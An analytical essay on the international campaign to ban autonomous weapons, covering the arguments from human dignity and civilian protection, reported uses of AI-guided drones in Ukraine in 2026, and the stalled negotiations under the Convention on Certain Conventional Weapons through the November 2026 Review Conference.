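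The ban on targeting people is stricter than the rest because it applies even when a human is in control. A machine can recognise a person only by matching a profile, such as a certain weight, heat or sound, and Docherty argues that killing on that basis violates human dignity. An antipersonnel mine also kills by matching a profile, though very crudely, so the campaigners had in effect connected the new weapon to the one they had already banned.

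### A ship's gun and a drone that hunts people

The difference between the two demands is easiest to see with the Phalanx, a gun that protects warships from incoming missiles. It can detect a missile and fire without waiting for an order, because the crew may have only seconds. The 2013 demand, read literally, would ban the Phalanx, even though the campaigners had not set out to ban such guns and no navy would give them up. Some governments tried to keep them out of the discussion by calling them "automatic" instead of "autonomous", but that only raised the question of how the two differed.

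The treaty proposed in 2019 would cover the Phalanx because it relies on sensors, but would probably not ban it. The Phalanx fires at missiles, not people, it works within tight limits, and the crew can override it. A navy could therefore keep it, provided the crew understood the system and used it within set limits. Docherty reaches the same conclusion about Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets.

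The 2013 ban and the 2019 proposal would both prohibit a drone that searches an area for anything with the heat profile of a human body and attacks it. It would make no difference if an operator watched the drone on a screen and could call it back, or if a better sensor made it more accurate, because the objection is to the drone targeting people.

A drone that looks for tanks is a harder case. It does not target people as such, so its legality would depend on whether anyone had meaningful control over it. Docherty suggests banning systems that are too complex for their users to understand, and gives machine learning as an example. Such a ban might have ruled out a few experimental weapons in 2020, but by 2026 it could rule out most drones that can recognise a target on their own.

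### How closely the campaign followed its predecessors

In 2019 Rosert and Sauer criticized the campaign for still leading with the landmine argument, that the weapon cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. That argument would no longer hold if engineers built a machine that could. It also implied that nothing was wrong with using such machines to kill soldiers. Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to put human dignity first, arguing that a machine that decides to kill someone reduces that person to a data point, whoever they are and however accurate the machine is.

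An obvious objection to a ban is that the victim is dead whether a person or a machine made the decision. Supporters of a ban answer that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary, and that a society which no longer has to feel responsible for killing will lose touch with its own norms. The second answer is more persuasive, because a soldier who fires a shell at a map reference doesn't recognise the humanity of the person it kills either, but he and his commanders have to live with having fired it.

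The following year the same two scholars compared the campaign with two that had succeeded: the one against blinding lasers, inside the CCW, and the one against antipersonnel mines, outside it. They looked at how campaigners had presented each weapon, whom they had mobilised and which institution they had used.

They found little wrong with the mobilisation. By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. Human Rights Watch and the UN Secretary-General supported it, and governments regularly acknowledged its influence. The problems were in the other two areas, where it had copied earlier campaigns too closely. "Mines maim civilians" and "blinding is cruel" are simple messages about particular injuries, and there was no equivalent for autonomy. The campaign wrongly treated autonomous weapons as a category of object, and it treated them as inherently indiscriminate, though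 they may not always be. It was also considering leaving the CCW with only 30 governments supporting it and none clearly leading.

The study recommended that campaigners argue mainly from human dignity and ask for a legal requirement of human control instead of a ban on a class of weapons. It also recommended that they stay in the CCW but press it to decide by majority vote, since consensus is the convention's custom and its text does not strictly require it.

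The campaign was already doing part of this. Article 36 had been promoting human control for seven years, and the treaty elements came out six months before the study, which acknowledges them. Christof Heyns had already raised dignity in 2013, and Williams had spoken of "a fundamental moral line" at the launch. The disagreement was about emphasis and about whether to keep calling for a ban as well. Here the campaign probably had the stronger case. A duty of control alone would leave each government to decide whether its own weapons complied. A ban on machines that target people is easier to explain and, as Docherty argues, more likely to create a stigma.

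The proposal for majority voting is the least convincing of the three. The governments that benefit from consensus would have to agree to give it up, and it is hard to see why they would. Since both of the earlier campaigns succeeded, the comparison cannot show which of their features mattered most, as its authors partly admit. It also does not fully cover cluster munitions, the case in which campaigners had to win an argument about definitions.

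### Whether autonomy would spare civilians

Some critics think a ban could do harm. Their best argument is that machines should be compared with real soldiers, not ideal ones. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and sometimes want revenge. A machine can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it first. It may aim better, and it can keep following its target when the enemy jams the link to its pilot. If these machines made fewer mistakes than people, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths.

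The campaigners' own history partly supports this argument. When negotiators exempted submunitions that can each find a single target in 2008, they treated a limited kind of autonomy as a protection for civilians. In some places, such as the high seas, there may also be no civilians to protect.

One reply is that a sensor cannot see whether someone is a civilian. A man with a rifle may be a farmer, and a soldier may be trying to surrender. Rosert and Sauer shared this view in 2019, when they thought it unlikely but not impossible that software would learn to make such judgements. Relying on this argument is riskier now, given how much AI has improved since.

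A better reply is that most of the benefit does not depend on removing the human. An operator can use the same sensors and software, and a weapon could be built to block fire on a likely civilian while still leaving the decision to attack to a person. The machine needs to decide alone only to act faster than a person can or to work without a radio link, and armies want those abilities mainly for military reasons. Even if each attack harmed fewer civilians, there might be many more attacks.

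The argument from dignity does not depend on the comparison, since it would hold even if machines made no mistakes. But anyone who relies on it alone has to accept that civilians might die who could have been saved, which is an awkward position for a humanitarian campaign.

### Reports from the battlefield

For years the easiest answer to the campaign was that the weapons did not exist, which was never quite true. Sauer notes that Israel's Harpy, which circles until it detects a radar and then attacks it, already selected its own targets. But it was built to attack radars, and few people outside the field had heard of it.

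In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a one-off test of quadcopters that flew to the front line and then switched to an AI mode called "Terminator", in which they were to attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). The account relies on a manufacturer's word. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions.

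The evidence is better for an attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that operators had sent the drone to the station but left it to choose its final target. The drone had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get around a building and blew up before reaching them.

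The drone was one of about six, none of which was transmitting a radio signal. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian investigators found no antenna for an operator, but they found an Nvidia minicomputer, a type costing a few hundred dollars, with images of the terrain and code for recognising targets. This evidence is fairly strong, but it comes from one side in the war, and the reporters photographed wreckage from other drones. Ukraine is testing similar systems in Crimea. At the time of the report, the only large-scale use of machine vision by either army was to follow targets that a person had already chosen.

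These cases make it hard to keep calling the weapons speculative. But they have not given the campaign the kind of evidence that landmine survivors provided, because a human pilot could have hit the same building and killed the same three people. Investigators had to examine the electronics to tell that this was a different kind of attack. The campaign's laser precedent is also much weaker now, because the campaign is no longer asking governments to give up something they have not tried, and two armies have a practical reason to want drones that work without a radio link.

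The two-part demand and the older argument have both survived. In November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked the CCW's Review Conference to work towards a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). The week before, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had made the older argument, warning that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

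On 3 December, after the conference had failed to agree on binding rules, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law blog, called for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. This target is narrower and more recognisable than "killer robots", and the wording recalls the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. But the ban might not have covered the drone in Zaporizhzhia, because it was searching for propane tanks rather than people.

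## Finding governments and a forum to negotiate the treaty

When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013, it had no government to lead the diplomacy and no forum for negotiations. It found a forum that November, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They held their first expert meeting in Geneva in May 2014 and were still discussing the weapons there twelve years later.

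### Three Review Conferences

The landmine and cluster munition campaigns each left the CCW after one failed Review Conference. Canada brought governments together five months after the conference that failed on landmines, and Norway announced the Oslo process on the last day of the one that failed on cluster munitions. Both efforts produced a treaty within 18 months.

Three CCW Review Conferences have considered autonomous weapons. In 2016 members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, and the *Final report* (2025) of the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties traces the group's later mandates to that decision. In December 2021 the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than 100 states, asked for a binding instrument. Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed one, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), and the Review Conference told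 the experts only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". UNA-UK thought this failure to agree on a binding instrument echoed the conditions that had led to the landmine and cluster munition treaties.

The talks then got worse. In March 2022, a few weeks after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to accept the agenda because its delegates could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions. The experts lost two of their five days and spent the other three in closed informal sessions. In July, Russia and India tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the draft report, and many governments, including the United States, defended the organisations. Russia also praised autonomous weapons because they cannot panic, to which Cuba replied that a tendency to panic might be a good thing.

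Progress resumed in November 2023, when members asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair wrote a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it from session to session. By September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70 of 128). Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring arm, reports these figures in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

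At the final session that month, Russia and the United States insisted on cuts, and the experts removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. They also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists these cuts but still calls the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. That judgment was probably right, since negotiators could have restored what was cut, though only if Russia and the United States had let them.

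### The missing sponsor

Just after the 2021 conference, Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who studies gatekeeper organisations, offered three explanations for the delay in World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*. First, the pandemic had reduced the informal contact in corridors and coffee shops that campaigners use to win over diplomats. Second, the harm was still speculative and no great power was leading the effort, as she says Russia had done for some earlier pre-emptive bans. Third, campaigners could not agree on what was wrong with the weapons, which made it easier for reluctant governments to divide them.

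The pandemic is the weakest of these, because it began more than three years after the 2016 conference and the talks continued for several years after it ended. The point about great powers is also doubtful. Carpenter cites blinding lasers, but Sweden and Switzerland took up that ban first. Her other points are stronger, although the campaign had already published a fairly clear treaty proposal by the time she wrote.

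Carpenter did not think the years in Geneva had been wasted, because she believed campaigners go to the CCW mainly to recruit friendly governments and expect the formal talks to fail. The diplomats who work on inhumane weapons all gather there. The campaigners lacked a state willing to host and pay for a separate process. She expected one to come forward fairly soon and predicted that when governments next met about a treaty, "it won't be in Geneva", but they met there the following March.

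Some governments support the campaign. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed treaty negotiations. Four of them had belonged to the core group on cluster munitions. Peru and Norway had also been members; a Peruvian diplomat drafted the compromise mandate, and Norway called for "a strong negotiation mandate". A group very like the old core group therefore exists, but it has worked inside the CCW, and none of its members has invited the others to a conference with a deadline, as Lloyd Axworthy did in 1996.

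Human Rights Watch found one reason for this in 2022. Some governments said privately that starting a rival process would make them seem to be undermining the CCW talks they had spent years asking for. Cost must also matter. The war in Ukraine most likely does too, because it has made European governments less willing to upset their allies over a weapon that might be useful against Russia.

### The case for leaving the CCW

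*An Agenda for Action*, which Bonnie Docherty wrote with students at Harvard, was the most detailed argument for moving the talks. It compares the CCW with the processes that produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch concluded that a successful process needs four things:

- a common purpose, so that everyone taking part has already accepted that there should be a treaty;
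- decisions by vote, usually with a two-thirds majority on matters of substance;
- a clear and ambitious deadline;
- inclusiveness, meaning a wide range of states together with United Nations agencies, campaigners and survivors.

The CCW had none of the first three, and Russia was attacking the fourth.

Governments could meet these conditions in two ways. The first is an independent process, like those led by Canada and Norway, in which the organisers write the rules and campaigners can attend the negotiations. The second is through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2016, 123 states voted there to open negotiations on a nuclear ban. States met in New York for a week in March 2017 and three more in June and July, and adopted the treaty with one vote against, from the Netherlands, and one abstention. Under a consensus rule, the Netherlands alone could have stopped it. But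 states shut campaigners and the ICRC out of the meetings that settled the final text.

Human Rights Watch told governments worried about the legitimacy of a treaty made outside the United Nations that the Mine Ban Treaty then had 164 members, compared with 126 for the CCW. It also noted that CCW members had called the convention "an appropriate framework" for the issue in 2019, which implies that there could be others.

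The comparison is useful, but it covers only processes that ended in a treaty, so it cannot show how often a group of governments with a common purpose and a deadline still fails to produce one. The conditions also conflict. A process that admits only governments already in favour of a treaty will reach agreement more easily, but it will be less inclusive, and the governments it leaves out include those with the weapons.

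### Conferences and votes outside Geneva

Sympathetic governments took some of this advice. Costa Rica hosted Latin American and Caribbean states in February 2023, and more than 30 of them called for a treaty. Caribbean, Asian and West African governments held regional meetings over the next 14 months. Austria then hosted more than 140 states at a conference in Vienna in April 2024. The conference resembled the start of the Oslo process, which had begun with far fewer states, but it ended with a summary by its Austrian chair rather than a commitment to finish a treaty by a set date.

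Austria and its partners also took the issue to the General Assembly. In November 2023 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed the first resolution on autonomous weapons with 164 votes in favour. According to Stop Killer Robots, 161 states supported the following year's resolution. On 29 October 2026 the committee passed another by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions.

Support therefore barely changed in three years, though it had little room to grow. More importantly, the United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against the one in 2026, alongside Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

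The 163 governments that voted for the resolution may not all want a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that the resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". An instrument need not be a treaty, so a government could vote for the resolution and still want voluntary guidelines. The resolution also sent the matter back to the CCW, which decides by consensus. No resolution has yet asked the Assembly to open its own negotiations, as it did on nuclear weapons, so nobody knows how many of the 163 would vote for such a resolution.

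### Before the November 2026 conference

Despite the case for leaving the CCW, the campaign supported it once more. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), published in August, told states that they "must mandate negotiations" at the Review Conference. António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline and made a joint appeal with the ICRC's president. But a year earlier the Eastern European states had given up their turn to nominate the conference's president, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025) blamed the difficulty of finding anyone on procedural blocking at past meetings. Julien Thöni, a Swiss ambassador, eventually took the post.

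Three plans had been proposed by early November. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold 2026), the seven states wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

The United States wanted five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarises the US working paper, which argued that governments can agree and update voluntary rules faster as technology changes. The United States also argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the risk to civilians. Its request for five more years weakens the argument about speed.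 Docherty told the *Guardian* that governments can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

Campaigners went into the conference saying that 130 states supported a treaty, but halfway through the week Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a lower figure. The 130 includes every state that has expressed general support since the monitoring began, however long ago, even if it is not a CCW member. The 98 covers only support expressed at this conference by the middle of the week, and only CCW members could fully take part. The lower number is probably the better guide to what governments would do in a negotiation, and it was still more than three-quarters of the CCW's membership.

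### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning, Monday 16 November. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the other delegations continued informally to get around its veto. On the last day, the exclusion of non-members caused a row in which Egypt's delegates shouted at the chair.

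Most delegations backed Schialer's plan early in the week, and about a dozen supported a one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account of what followed. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the outcome, but he gives the wording at each stage, so readers can judge the changes themselves.

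By Thursday evening every operative part of the plan was in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Few people in the room seemed to understand the term, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. Overnight, supporters of a treaty gave up more. The proposal changed from a framework protocol to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then to the same instrument with the presumption removed.

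At about two in the morning the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Delegates announced the deal an hour later.

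Russia and the United States both resisted binding rules but behaved differently. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was filibustering while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. China reportedly expressed support for a new protocol, or at least a willingness to accept one.

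The experts' mandate is to develop an instrument by consensus and report in 2028. It leaves the form open, so they could produce a binding protocol with prohibitions or voluntary guidelines, and any one government can block either. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty.

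The optimistic view has a little support. In 2021 members asked the experts to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2026 they asked for "an instrument", which at least implies a document, though at that rate of progress a treaty is a long way off.

### Whether anyone will go elsewhere

In October, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". States accepted a weaker mandate anyway. A Brazilian diplomat told *Politico* that the governments that wanted rules had been afraid of leaving with nothing.

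A weak CCW mandate does not stop states from negotiating elsewhere, as Norway showed in 2006. Before the 2026 conference, Belgium warned that failure "would significantly weaken" confidence in the convention. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute urged states to work "both within and beyond" it. Løvold concluded on 21 November that states serious about the issue would have to pursue rules elsewhere.

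Governments have been quieter. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a binding treaty. Three days later, its president argued at the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). Her argument supports rules but leaves open where states should make them. By early December, two weeks after the outcome, no government appeared to have announced a separate process, whereas Norway had announced one for cluster munitions in less than a day.

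### A treaty without the strongest armies

A process outside the CCW would almost certainly begin without Russia and the United States. The main objection is that the treaty would bind the governments that matter least. The United States similarly argues in its working paper that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratify it. Russia and the United States also stayed out of the landmine and cluster munition treaties, but many armies could give up mines without losing much. Autonomy may be worth much more to them, because it works without a radio link. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

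Human Rights Watch answers that when the opponents of a treaty stay away, the others can write a stronger text, as happened with nuclear weapons. It adds that a strong treaty stigmatises the weapon, which restrains even governments that never join. Carpenter agrees that the earlier treaties "dramatically altered" how non-signatories behaved. She also suggests that the nuclear ban may have helped bring about a joint statement in January 2022 by the five main nuclear powers that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The statement is weak evidence of the ban's influence, because Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985.

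The record on mines is better evidence that stigma can work, at least until a government thinks it needs the weapon to survive. But stigma also depends on knowing who used the weapon, and an army accused of using an autonomous drone can claim that a pilot was flying it. The stigma created by a treaty would probably lead governments to deny using such weapons well before it led them to stop.

The objection is less convincing about which countries matter. Because the electronics are cheap, many small states and armed groups will be able to get these weapons. Rules that bound a hundred governments would limit where the weapons spread, even if the largest armies kept theirs. How much depends on the suppliers, and Israel and Turkey, which both export drones, are among the countries resisting a treaty.

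Britain, France, Germany and Japan could probably make the most difference. They joined the cluster munition treaty even after losing most of the argument over what it would ban. They have resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons or sought a compromise, but they have never had to choose whether to join a treaty. The talks will not produce one as long as they need Russia's consent.
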